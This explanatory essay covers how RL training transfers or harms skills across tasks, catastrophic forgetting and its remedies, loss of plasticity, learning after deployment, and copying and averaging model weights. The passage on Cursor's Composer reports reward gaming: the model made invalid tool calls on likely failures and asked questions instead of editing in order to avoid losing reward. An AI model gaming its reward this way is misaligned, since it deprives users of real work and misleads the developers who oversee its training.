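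The evidence for an overall gain is stronger than the evidence for most of the individual gains. When Mehta and colleagues pooled the benchmarks, counting two overlapping versions of Terminal-Bench as one, they found an average gain of 7 points, with a 95% interval from 3 to 11. But they ran the trained model only once on each benchmark, and the gains on SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-Marathon, taken alone, could be due to chance. The 67.4% starting score on Terminal-Bench also comes from another organisation's runs. The team works for Surge AI, which built the training tasks and so has an interest in their value. All six benchmarks involve software or other technical work at a computer, so they don't test whether the model became worse at other tasks, such as drafting a letter to a client.

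### Predicting environments and playing games

An agent that can predict what its actions will do should choose better ones. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026), Alibaba's Qwen team built a model that takes the history of a session and the agent's latest action, and predicts what the environment will return. For example, it predicts what the terminal will print after a command, but it doesn't choose the command.

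In one experiment, the Qwen team trained a general Qwen model with RL on terminal data only. Its score for predicting terminal responses rose from 32.8 to 47.0. Its scores also rose in three environments it hadn't trained on, from 52.0 to 63.5 for software engineering, from 20.2 to 32.0 for web search, and from 53.5 to 58.5 for the replies of outside tools. The team concludes that the model learned general facts about how environments respond to actions and how errors spread.

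The gains appeared within the first ten training steps, which suggests a simpler explanation for at least part of them. The starting model had not been trained to predict environments, but it may already have contained much information about search engines. It may have needed only to learn to imitate one closely, without commenting or helping. Training on terminal data can teach this behavior quickly, and the behavior would then help in every environment.

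A separate experiment tested whether prediction training helps an agent act. The team trained a model to predict single responses, this time from terminals and other sources, and then had it do whole jobs with tools. Its score rose from 33.3% to 39.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from 62.3 to 71.3 on a test of calling software functions, a type of task absent from the prediction data. On one job, both the original model and the trained one found that a mail server was rejecting messages to a mailing list. The trained model correctly predicted that the server would check the recipient before the delivery route, and it fixed the list of recipients. The original model had the order wrong and kept changing the route until time ran out.

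For *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) used the same recipe to train separate copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 100 text-based games, 100 mathematics problems or 100 coding problems. They then tested these copies and the untrained model on 3,100 short problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection that includes algebra, graphs and logic puzzles. When each answer could run to about 32,000 tokens, the untrained model got 56.0% right, the code-trained one 59.0%, the mathematics-trained one 62.3% and the game-trained one 63.5%.

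That is good evidence that training on games helped, but weak evidence that games are better than mathematics. The game-trained model led by 1.2 points, and the researchers trained each model only once. Their interval of 0.4 to 2.0 points accounts for the choice of test problems but not for variation between training runs, which could easily be as large as the lead. The mathematics-trained model was ahead with limits of about 2,000 or 8,000 tokens. The games also had the advantage of variety, because a game can produce new situations indefinitely, while the other two models trained on a fixed set of 100 problems.

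The gains did not extend to every task. The game-trained model scored 78.4% on recent mathematics competitions, compared with 78.6% before training. Its score fell from 9.6% to 7.2% on one set of software repairs and rose from 8.0% to 8.9% on another, but Creus Castanyer and colleagues regard both changes as inconclusive.

### Losses outside the training environment

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found mostly negative transfer. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with RL in one environment at a time and tested it in the others. The environments included WebShop, a simulated online shop; Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target; ALFWorld, which involves household tasks; and SciWorld, which involves similar tasks in a laboratory. Because the original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, they first prepared two starting versions,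 one by giving it a little RL in WebShop and the other by training it to imitate worked examples.

RL raised success in the training environment by 20 to 61 percentage points, but success fell in 16 of the 18 comparisons with an environment outside that training run. When training began from the second starting version, for instance, success in SciWorld dropped from 18.0% to 10.0% after training in ALFWorld and to 13.0% after training in Sokoban. ALFWorld resembles SciWorld much more than Sokoban does, so tasks that look alike to a person don't necessarily transfer well. The paper describes Sokoban as giving "stronger generalization", but training in it also lowered success in SciWorld, though by less than training in ALFWorld did.

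The team looked for features of the environments that went with smaller losses. Sokoban and SciWorld, where training did the least damage overall, require long plans and give the agent a fair amount of text to read at each step. ALFWorld, where training did the most damage to the second version, gives it the least text. Four environments are too few to establish a pattern, so the researchers changed the amount of text directly. During half of the training episodes, they added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall or the contents of a shopping page on a nearby screen. This raised average success in the other environments by 6% to 43% in relative terms. Training in WebShop had cut the second version's success in ALFWorld from 21.9% to 17.0%, but training with the added text increased it to 25.8%.

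A plausible reason is that in a sparse environment the model can learn to react to fixed features of the page, whereas distractions make it look for what the task needs. The effect of written reasoning fits this explanation. When the team trained the second version in Sokoban without letting it reason before each move, it improved by 61 points there instead of 36, but its success rate in ALFWorld was 9.2% instead of 20.0%. However, a model trained in WebShop without reasoning did better in Sokoban than one trained there with reasoning.

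How much RL on one task harmed another also depended on what the model had learned before RL. After RL in Sokoban, success in WebShop fell by 56% in relative terms for the first starting version but by only 11% for the second, which had been trained on worked examples that included WebShop. Those examples did not include Sokoban, and RL in WebShop cut the second version's Sokoban success from 14.1% to 9.0%, while the first version's stayed near 12.5%. This result shows that protecting some old skills can make others more likely to weaken.

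### The same problems, two models

Whether transfer is positive or negative can depend on the starting model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems with the same RL method. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many tests in other subjects, one improved and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but did not improve all its other results.

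Fine-tuning on worked solutions did more damage. Gemma got worse on every kind of test outside mathematics, while Qwen got worse on many and better on a few. The solutions came from a larger Qwen model, so they were probably closer to how the smaller Qwen already reasoned. The comparison is imperfect because the Qwen model was a base model and the Gemma model had already been trained to follow instructions. It still shows that a developer can't predict transfer from the training data alone.

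Cheng and colleagues explain these results with a model in which an AI system first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. RL makes the strategies that earn rewards more likely, and this preference spreads to other problems that the network represents in a similar way. In the limit of complete training, only the strategies with the most support from the training problems remain, in the same proportions to one another as before training.

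Suppose a ledger's totals don't match, and the agent compares it with the bank statement 50% of the time, looks for duplicate entries 30% of the time, and recomputes everything from the invoices 20% of the time. If training in country A supports only the first two methods, their probabilities in the limit become 62.5% and 37.5%, and the agent never recomputes. In country B, the agent is then more likely to catch a fault that only a search for duplicates can find, but it can't catch one that only recomputing can find, even though training never punished recomputing there. Actual training stops well before this limit, so a neglected method becomes rare instead of disappearing.

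The model fits the finding that transfer depends on the combination of base model, training tasks and target task. It assumes that the network has a fixed library of strategies. This simplifies the mathematics but leaves out the possibility that training adds a new strategy.

### Single operations and whole jobs

A developer might hope to avoid these problems by teaching an agent small, reusable operations and letting it combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with data structures, the standard ways programs organise information. One version of a model practised single operations, such as inserting a number at a given place in a list. Another practised sequences in which each operation used the result of the one before. Both versions had the same number of training steps.

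Training models on single operations improved those operations but gave little or no help with sequences that mixed insertions and deletions. Training on sequences improved the sequences and generally helped with single operations too. This held for three small models from different developers. The effect was most extreme on a task that required working out several branches and then merging them. All versions could do the separate operations almost perfectly, but the accuracy of the model trained only on those operations fell to nearly zero as the merged tasks got longer.

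Part of the difficulty is that errors compound. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 30 dependent steps without an error only about 55% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it would succeed about 86% of the time. Improving single operations should therefore help a great deal, provided that an operation is no harder in the middle of a job than on its own. He et al. point out that it often is harder, because the agent has to work from intermediate results it never saw in single-step practice. Keeping track of those results and switching between operations are separate skills.

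An AI tax agent that practices classifying invoices and calculating depreciation separately may not get much better at preparing complete tax returns. Practice on complete returns covers both tasks, as well as carrying figures from one to the other, but complete returns take longer to produce and check.

### Why the results differ

These experiments are compatible because they started from different models and asked different questions. The coding model in Mehta's study was already close to success on many tasks. Of its 83 failed attempts at DeepSWE, 59% passed at least four-fifths of the tests for the new feature. A little more care could turn many of these failures into successes. Liu's team used a much smaller, older model that succeeded in the other environments less than 40% of the time. It had less ability for training to build on, and that ability was apparently easy to disrupt.

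Variety in the training tasks probably matters as well. When training mixes 1,700 coding tasks or 100 games, a trick that works on only one task earns little of the total reward, so training favours whatever works on many. Training in a single shop or a single house rewards habits that suit only that place. This is an inference from comparing the studies, since none of them varied the number of tasks while keeping everything else fixed. One domain can be enough, at least when its sessions are diverse and the job stays the same, because training on terminal sessions alone improved the prediction of other environments.

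The distance between tasks explains some of the remaining differences, if distance means how much the required abilities differ. The coding model's skills transferred to other coding tasks. The game-trained model improved on short puzzles but not clearly on software repair, which requires programming knowledge that games don't teach. Household tasks look like laboratory tasks, but training on household tasks hurt performance on laboratory tasks more than training on the box puzzle did.

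Measured transfer also depends on how the test is set up. In the GlyphBench study, the untrained model hit the 32,000-token limit on 22.6% of its answers, and the game-trained model on 6.5%. The game-trained model also used fewer tokens on average, about 7,700 instead of 12,100. Some of its gain in reasoning may therefore come from finishing its answers before the limit. Training on mathematics or code also reduced the number of cut-off answers, so this effect doesn't explain the differences between the three kinds of training. It is, however, one reason their ranking changed with the token limit.

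### Does "a way of finishing work" transfer?

Mehta's team draws a stronger conclusion from its coding experiment, arguing that the model already had most of the knowledge it needed and that training transferred "a way of finishing work". The researchers compared the old and new models' work on the same tasks. In one task with 20 requirements, the old model built almost the whole feature but put two functions in the wrong place, so it failed 16 of 137 tests. The new model put them where the specification required and passed every test. Another task involved solving equations in two dimensions with no reference answer. The old model wrongly decided that one dimension was enough, then tested its program against data based on the same mistake. The new model made up a two-dimensional problem with a known answer and used it as an independent check. The training set contained no tasks of this kind.

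These examples support the claim, but the team chose them from tasks that the old model had failed and the new one had passed, which will make the new model look more careful. A fairer comparison would include tasks where the new model failed and the old one succeeded, and would be judged by a reader who didn't know which model was which. The figures on near misses come only from DeepSWE, so they can't show that the old model also had the knowledge for the hardest Terminal-Bench tasks, where it solved almost nothing. The researchers also didn't train a second model on tasks with the same subject matter but a different reward, which would have shown whether the rule against breaking old functions taught the model to protect them.

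Better evidence would come from training on unrelated work that rewards the same habits. The Surge AI team mentions an earlier experiment of its own in which training on office tasks, none of them software engineering, raised a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro from 20.5% to 26.3%. Knowledge of programming can't easily explain that gain. The Qwen team's mail server case, however, looks more like a gain in knowledge, or at least in the use of it, because success depended on the order in which one program does two things. So even if habits of checking transfer, they may not be the only thing that does.

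Alternatively, training may have taught nothing new and only brought out abilities the model already had. To test this, researchers let the original model try each problem many times. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time will almost certainly solve it at least once in 50 attempts. If training then raises its success rate to 90%, training has made it far more reliable at something it could already do. Mehta's team gave neither model repeated attempts, so the team's results can't rule out this explanation.

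The Berkeley study of Qwen and Gemma did make this comparison, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Most often, and especially in mathematics, the trained model did better on a single attempt but solved fewer problems in total. This suggests that training made the model favor methods it already used and made some others too rare to find. But on a planning task called BoxNet, training increased the number of problems Qwen could solve, at least within 1,024 attempts. Its success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% on one attempt and from 34.0% to 51.0% over 1,024.

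Cheng's team also compared the methods that each version of Qwen used in 16 answers per question. The trained model used an average of 2.66 methods per question, down from 3.24 for the original model, but 12.7% of its answers used a method that didn't appear in any of the original model's 16 answers to that question. Those methods may not be new, because a method that the original model used 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time. The results could therefore reflect a change in how often the model uses its existing methods, though they don't prove that training never creates new ones.

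Training could both bring out an existing ability and teach a model to finish its work. The original coding model often tested its programs, but only on cases the programs already handled. Training may have led it to routinely use a better kind of testing that it could already do. By a strict standard, such as 98 acceptable returns out of 100, that change still counts as gaining a skill, because an ability that appears once in ten attempts doesn't meet the standard.

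When a firm adds country B, an agent that has learned to reconcile accounts and check its totals in country A will probably do the same for B. But however careful it is, it can't supply tax rates it never learned, so B's rates have to come from further training or from a document the agent reads.

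## Keeping old skills while learning new ones

If the firm trains its agent only on returns from country B, the agent's returns for country A may get much worse within days. Researchers call a large, abrupt loss of skill catastrophic forgetting. In continual learning, a system keeps acquiring skills without losing the ones it has.

### Why new training erases old skills

Suppose a network has a single weight, w. The best value of w is 2 for task A and −1 for task B, and the error on each task is the squared difference between w and that task's best value. After training on A, w is 2. Training on B alone then lowers w to −1, where the error on B is zero and the error on A is 9. A's examples are no longer in the training data, so the training calculation doesn't take the rise in A's error into account.

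Training on both tasks together minimises (w − 2)² + (w + 1)² and ends at w = 0.5, with an error of 2.25 on each task, so the network does neither properly. If each task has its own weight, one can stay at 2 and the other at −1, and both errors are zero, but the system then has to identify which task it is doing.

With more weights, the conflict is often avoidable. Suppose there are two weights, u and v. A needs u = 2 and ignores v, while B needs u + v = −1. Setting u = 2 and v = −3 satisfies both. But if the network starts at u = 2 and v = 0 and trains on B alone, every step changes u and v equally, because B's error depends only on their sum. Training ends at u = 0.5 and v = −1.5, so the network loses A even though it had room for both skills. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) gives the same explanation for large networks, which is that training on B changes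 weights that matter for A.

### Rehearsing old examples

The simplest remedy is to mix some of A's returns into the training on B. In the two-weight network, this leads to u = 2 and v = −3, the only setting with no error on either task.

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) measured the benefit of rehearsal on a language model that learned several batches of facts in sequence. After five later updates, the model retained 19.3% of the first batch without rehearsal and 84.8% with it. But a model trained in sequence with rehearsal recalled only 31.0% of all 3,000 facts, compared with 61.2% for a model trained on them all at once. Rehearsing the new facts also didn't fully protect the model's older abilities. Over a cycle of six batches, its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by 13.7 points, and its scores on three other general tests fell by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

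Rehearsal requires the firm to keep old examples, which its clients may not allow, and to pay for training on them again. If it adds ten countries one at a time and rehearses all the earlier ones in full, it pays for 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 countries' worth of training instead of 10. Rehearsing only a tenth of each earlier country's returns would reduce that to 14.5. A firm that starts from another company's model also usually lacks the data behind the model's general abilities.

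The most extreme option is to discard the network and train a new one on the old and new data together. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the most common way to add a substantial amount of new data, and notes that each retraining of a large language model may cost millions of dollars. For smaller updates, a developer can keep training the existing network on the new data mixed with some of the old.

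### Penalising changes to important weights

The 2016 paper proposed a method that needs no old examples during the new training, called elastic weight consolidation. While training on B, the developer minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)².

Here θ*ᵢ is the value of weight i after training on A, and Fᵢ estimates how strongly the network's answers on A depend on that weight. The constant λ sets how strongly the penalty protects A. In the two-weight network, the answers on A depend on u but not on v, so F is positive for u and zero for v. The penalty keeps u at 2, and training on B moves v to −3.

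When both tasks depend on the same weight, the penalty can only produce a compromise. In the one-weight network, w moves almost to −1 under a weak penalty, but stays near 2 under a strong one, so the network never learns B. The method must also store an old value and an importance estimate for every weight. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) tested it on handwritten digits with shuffled pixels or rotated images, in a replication that reuses the original paper's title. It greatly reduced forgetting but made learning new tasks slightly less efficient. The method is now mostly of historical interest for language models, although later work still uses the idea of limiting change.

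### Giving each skill its own weights

The firm can also leave the base model alone and train a separate adapter for each country. Training B's adapter doesn't change A's, so the agent keeps its skill in A whenever it uses A's adapter. However, something has to choose the right adapter for each job, which is harder when a company has branches in both countries. While working in B, the agent may also learn a better way to check totals, but that improvement stays in B's adapter. According to Transformer's early 2026 article *Teaching AI to learn*, an adapter takes up only about as much memory as a short phone video, but the approach doesn't work for large changes of skill.

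Adapters protect old skills only if they stay separate. A developer who trains one shared adapter on country after country can overwrite A's skill in the adapter instead of in the base model. Merging each new adapter into the base model has a similar problem, because the changes accumulate. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) warns that enough of these changes to a shared network will eventually erode its general abilities. It compares both methods with writing to a large lookup table inside the model, where each task changes only the rows its own text uses.

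### Training on the model's own outputs

Fine-tuning on expert returns trains the model to imitate text that someone else wrote, whereas RL trains it on answers it has just written, which researchers call on-policy training. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested whether this difference affects forgetting.

Researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. For each task, they trained dozens of versions by RL and by imitation, with different settings, and then tested the models' older skills. Among versions that did equally well on the new task, those trained by RL kept more of their older skills. Their scores on those skills hardly changed as they learned the new task, while the versions trained by imitation got substantially worse at other tasks as they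 improved on the new one.

The team's explanation uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log[q(y)/p(y)].

The agent in the earlier example handles a mismatched ledger by checking the bank statement (50% of the time), looking for duplicates (30%) or recomputing everything (20%). Suppose only the first two methods work on the new task. If the agent drops recomputing and keeps the others in proportion, its divergence from the original is log(1/0.8), or about 0.22. If it imitates an expert who always looks for duplicates, the divergence is log(1/0.3), or about 1.20. Either way, the agent succeeds every time on the new task, but imitating the expert changes it far more. Shenfeld's team proves, under simplifying assumptions, that RL with a pass-or-fail reward ends at the successful behaviour closest to the agent's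 original behaviour.

To test whether this divergence predicts forgetting, the team taught a small network to recognise digits and clothes, then trained it further on digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so the network could succeed in many ways. The divergence on digits accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes. The best predictor was KL(p‖q), with the original probabilities first, while the proof uses the reverse. In the language models, the figure was 71%. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34% to 58%, even when they counted changes that mattered for the old task more heavily. This is a problem for elastic weight consolidation, which limits those changes.

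RL was not essential for limiting forgetting. The researchers also trained the network to imitate digit labels that were correct and as close as possible to its existing answers, and this caused even less forgetting than RL. In a separate test on chemistry, a method that trained only on the model's own correct answers, without penalising wrong ones, did about as well as RL. The firm could therefore have its agent prepare returns for country B, keep the ones a reviewer accepts and train on those.

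The experiments used fairly small models, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a larger divergence damages old skills. The Llama experiments and Cheng and colleagues' work showed that RL can also cause substantial forgetting. The evidence supports choosing RL over imitation when both are possible, but the firm would still have to test the agent's old skills afterwards.

### Self-distillation

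RL needs a way to score answers, but a firm may have only a collection of expert returns. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to train on-policy from such examples, using the same model as both teacher and student.

For the tax agent, the student receives a company's accounts and writes the return. The teacher receives the same accounts and an expert's finished return. At each point in the student's return, the teacher computes its own probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's, so the teacher improves during training without changing abruptly.

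This works only if the model can make good use of the example. On a test of tool use, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct succeeded 42% of the time without examples and 100% with the relevant one in view. Its answers with the example in view were about half as far from its original behaviour as those of a model trained by imitation, measured by KL divergence. The researchers then trained the same model separately on each of three skills and averaged its scores on six tests of older abilities. The average was 65.5 before training.

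| New skill | New-skill score before | After imitation | After self-distillation | Old skills after imitation | Old skills after self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

Some scores fell by more than the average. After the chemistry training, the model's score for following instructions fell from 74.3 to 35.3 with imitation, and to 66.8 with self-distillation. A tax firm might care more about that drop than about the average.

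In another experiment, one model learned all three skills in sequence. With self-distillation it kept each skill as it learned the next, while with imitation each skill declined once training on the next one began. The gains also remained when the researchers allowed up to 128 attempts per problem, so training had done more than make the model more consistent at problems it could already sometimes solve. The experiment covered only three skills, though, and an agent that is supposed to keep learning for years would need many more.

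Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computing as imitation and four times as long. It did worse than imitation with a 3-billion-weight model, which couldn't learn enough from the examples, but beat imitation by four points with 7 billion weights and by seven points with 14 billion. It also had difficulty teaching a model to write out its reasoning if the model didn't already do so. Sometimes the student copied phrases such as "Based on the text…" when it had been given no text.

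### Losing the ability to learn

A network can keep its old skills and still become worse at learning new ones, which is called loss of plasticity. Researchers can detect forgetting by testing the network on an old task, but to detect loss of plasticity they train it on a new task as difficult as the earlier ones and check whether it still learns as well.

Dohare and colleagues gave networks thousands of small tasks in sequence, each to tell two kinds of picture apart. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse. In another experiment, the team kept training a network on all the old classes as it added new ones, to rule out forgetting. The network was more accurate at first than one retrained from scratch, but its accuracy was 5% lower by the time it had 100 classes. A simulated ant trained by RL improved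 for about 3 million steps and then got worse. After 20 million steps it failed every time, even though its task had never changed.

Many of the networks' units had stopped responding. A common kind of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If training pushes that total below zero for every example, small changes to the unit's weights no longer affect its output, so training can't make it respond again. The researchers kept resetting a tiny share of the least-used units to random values, which maintained plasticity in their tests. Keeping all the weights small also helped.

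These networks were much smaller than language models, and the researchers said a systematic study of large language models would be too expensive. So it is unclear how many updates a tax agent could take before it had this problem. A firm that wants to find out can give the agent a comparable new task every few months and record how much training the agent needs to learn it.

### What learns after release

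Some AI products in 2026 do update their models' weights after release. Cursor, the programming software company, retrains its Composer model on how users respond to its work. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that collects billions of tokens from user sessions, turns the responses into rewards, adjusts the weights and tests the new version for regressions before release. The cycle takes about five hours, short enough to keep the training data nearly on-policy. Users kept 2.28% more of the new version's edits than of the previous version's, and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

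Composer also learned things that Cursor didn't want. At first, the training discarded any attempt with an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to avoid risky edits by asking questions, because it lost no reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed both problems, but an agent that learns from customers needs monitoring for problems like these as long as it keeps learning.

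Trajectory, a startup, sells a similar service to other companies. Inc. Russia reported in November 2026 that customers can connect an open model to their own application, collect feedback on the model's work and have the platform retrain it automatically. Harvey, which makes legal software, uses the platform to train models in contract analysis.

The best-known assistants mostly keep notes instead of updating their weights. Transformer explains that Claude's memory of a user is stored in a separate database, and that its weights don't change after release. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested this approach on simulated banking tasks. After each attempt, the system turned feedback into short written lessons and retrieved the relevant ones later. This avoids the risk of forgetting that comes with a weight update, as well as the training infrastructure and new safety tests it would require.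 The lessons also helped a different model that read them.

Notes can still change what an agent does. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues argue that tests at release miss whatever a system learns later, whether through memory or weights. *RADE* (2026) recommends reserving weight updates for patterns that have proved stable, and testing old abilities before and after each update. The tax firm could write down a client's new address today, but wait until the end of the year to train the agent on a new kind of return.

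### Research at the large laboratories

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the company was exploring whether models could go on learning after training, according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026). In October, Google Research described a "sleep" phase for language models. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* reports that during this phase the model stops taking input and moves recent information into fresh weights reserved for it. The model then generates practice material that mixes subjects and trains on a selection of it. The method combines separate weights with a form of rehearsal. When a model learned several unfamiliar languages in sequence, its performance on the earlier ones hardly fell. Google has presented this as research and hasn't announced a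 product that uses it.

Bing Liu, a continual learning researcher at the University of Illinois Chicago, told the publication Transformer that an earlier Google design from the same line of work probably just made the model forget a little less. He said people still had to prepare its training data, whereas a person at work has to notice what is worth learning. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. In July, the survey *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) still listed lifelong memory without full retraining among the central open problems.

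The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports on a November preprint in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them directly and raised its score on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But every session started again from the original weights, so the experiment didn't test whether the model could keep one improvement while making another.

### Is learning on the job the main missing ability?

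Patel wrote in 2025 that the lack of continual learning was a huge obstacle to general AI and would take more than a few years to overcome. Sutskever agreed that it was a major gap. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks larger systems with more context will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz claims only that models could transform the world without continual learning, which could be true even if Lambert is wrong.

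Regular retraining has already achieved a lot. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that further training accounted for 18 months of improvement. Retraining can also combine lessons from many users. But a large developer is unlikely to retrain its main model on a lesson that matters to only one firm, such as which client always sends the wrong bank statement, so the agent has to keep it in notes or the firm has to train its own version.

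Long contexts can hold a lot of this. If the tax agent learns 20 things every working day and writes 200 tokens about each, its notes reach about a million tokens in a year. Transformer reports that several models can take in one to two million tokens at once. The harness also doesn't have to load all the notes, only the relevant ones.

A harder problem is that the notes may not contain what the agent learned. GPT-6 Astra did much worse at ARC-AGI-3's games when it had only its own notes than when it also kept its hidden reasoning. Those games are short. Over months of work, an agent would have to discard or compress most of its reasoning, so it would be closer to having only its notes. This favours Patel's view for jobs that depend on accumulated judgement, though better notes might close much of the gap.

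Notes and periodic retraining are probably enough for work with clear instructions and quick feedback. There is little direct evidence on whether they are enough for a job that people learn over years. A fair test would be to give two copies of the same agent a year of one firm's work, let one keep notes and retrain the other every month, and then compare their returns on unfamiliar clients and their remaining skill in country A.

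## Copying a whole trained system to other machines

A firm that has trained one agent for both countries can copy the agent's weights for its next office instead of repeating the training. The copy is exact only because the weights are digital.

### Digital and mortal computation

A digital chip stores each bit as one of two clearly different electrical states, so small disturbances don't change it. A copy of a copy is therefore as good as the original. The weights also work the same way on the new machine, because its chips carry out the same arithmetic. (Chips that add numbers in a different order may round them slightly differently, so two copies can occasionally choose different words.)

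People can't copy what they have learned directly from one brain to another. In a June 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop neural networks, said that seeing all the connection strengths in another person's brain wouldn't help him, because his own neurons work slightly differently and have different connections.

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton calls computation "mortal" when what a machine learns depends on the peculiarities of its own hardware, because the knowledge is lost when that hardware fails. He calls digital models immortal because anyone who has stored the weights can run them on new machines.

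Engineers could build mortal computers, whose trained weights work properly only on the hardware they were trained on. Suppose an analog chip represents each weight with a physical component, and one component passes 7% more current than designed. Training can compensate by setting that weight to 2.00 where the task needs 2.14. On a second chip, where the same component passes 6% too little current, that setting produces an effective weight of 1.88. A large network would have billions of such errors.

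*A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains that an analog chip saves energy by using its own physics to do the calculation, which also makes the result sensitive to variations in manufacturing. *Mortal Computation* (2023) argues that general AI may require this kind of hardware. But a system trained on such hardware could not be copied exactly to another machine. Hinton says that a newer analog machine would have to learn by imitating an older one's outputs, a process he calls slow and painful.

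The gears to ascension (2023), a pseudonymous writer, thinks in *Hinton* that this overstates the difficulty. An engineer might scan the old chip, build an approximate copy and then train the copy to imitate the original, which could work better than imitation alone. The writer more or less admits that this is speculation. A reader commented that analog chips would have to be several orders of magnitude cheaper to make up for the loss of copying.

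### Two terabytes and a sentence

A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each fills 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A connection that carries 100 gigabits a second can send it in

16,000 billion bits ÷ 100 billion bits per second = 160 seconds.

Hinton told his interviewer that a sentence holds perhaps 100 bits and that people are lucky to exchange 10 bits a second. At that rate, reading out the weights would take about 51,000 years. The connection in this example is ten billion times as fast as speech, consistent with his statement that digital systems are "billions of times better" at sharing information. His abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, from the same month, uses "millions" instead, so these figures are best taken as rough illustrations.

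The two figures also measure different things. The 2 terabytes measure storage, and a useless network with random weights takes up just as much space. Developers can often round weights from 16 bits to 4 with little loss of quality, so many of the bits contribute very little. Hinton's 100 bits for a sentence is closer to a measure of what the listener couldn't have predicted, and the listener uses existing knowledge to work out most of what follows from it. For example, "Country B no longer lets companies deduct entertainment" is a short sentence, but it could change how someone who already knows tax law prepares thousands of returns.

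Copying also replaces the receiver, whereas a sentence adds to what the listener knows. If the second office already had an agent that knew its local clients, loading the first office's weights in its place would discard whatever the local agent had stored in its own weights.

Copying is most useful when nobody can put the skill into words. For example, an agent may have learned from 50,000 tax returns to recognize suspicious ledgers by a pattern that nobody can describe. Copying its weight file transfers the whole skill. When a single tax rate changes, sending the other agents a sentence with the new rate is better than copying the weights.

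### Starting many copies

Once the firm has the file, it can start ten copies or a thousand. They can all prepare returns at the same time, and the firm pays for training only once. But the copies don't automatically share what they learn, so if the copy in one office works out that a supplier misdates its invoices, something has to pass this on to the others.

The 160 seconds covers only the transfer. The firm also needs permission to copy the model and equipment to run it. A company that sells access to its model over the internet usually keeps the weights, so a customer can open more sessions but can't move the model elsewhere or retrain it freely. With an open-weight model, the firm can download the file, but it still needs chips with enough memory. If each chip holds 200 gigabytes, the weights fill ten of them, and the context needs additional memory.

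The agent's tools and notes, which the harness keeps outside the weights, need a separate transfer.

### Learning in step

Copies can also pool what they learn during training. Suppose a developer starts M copies with the same weights θ and gives each a different batch of returns. Each copy calculates how its weights should change to reduce its own errors. The machines then average these changes, and every copy applies the average:

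θ ← θ − η × (1/M) Σₘ ∇Lₘ(θ),

where Lₘ is the error on copy m's batch and η is the step size. All the copies started with the same weights and made the same change, so they are still identical and can repeat the process with new batches.

This works because the direction that reduces the average error is the average of the directions that reduce the separate errors. If the batches are the same size, the result is the same as one machine would get from all of them together. A thousand copies can therefore learn from a thousand batches in about the time one copy takes to learn from one, plus communication time. Hinton says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

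Averaging doesn't remove conflicts between tasks. If one copy of the earlier one-weight network trains on task A and another on task B, averaging them at every step brings both to w = 0.5, the same compromise that one network reaches when it trains on both tasks.

### Averaging less often

Exchanging updates at every step requires very fast connections. If a step takes 20 seconds of computing and sending a full set of updates takes 160 seconds, the chips compute only 11% of the time. If the copies exchange updates every 500 steps, the chips compute about 98% of the time.

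DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, uses this approach. Each copy trains alone for H steps on its own share of the data. The system then averages the changes in the copies' weights and uses the result to update the common weights they started from. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), plain averaging of the weights gives clearly worse models than an update with momentum, which carries over part of the changes from earlier rounds. Hinton's description of copies "simply averaging" their weights leaves out momentum.

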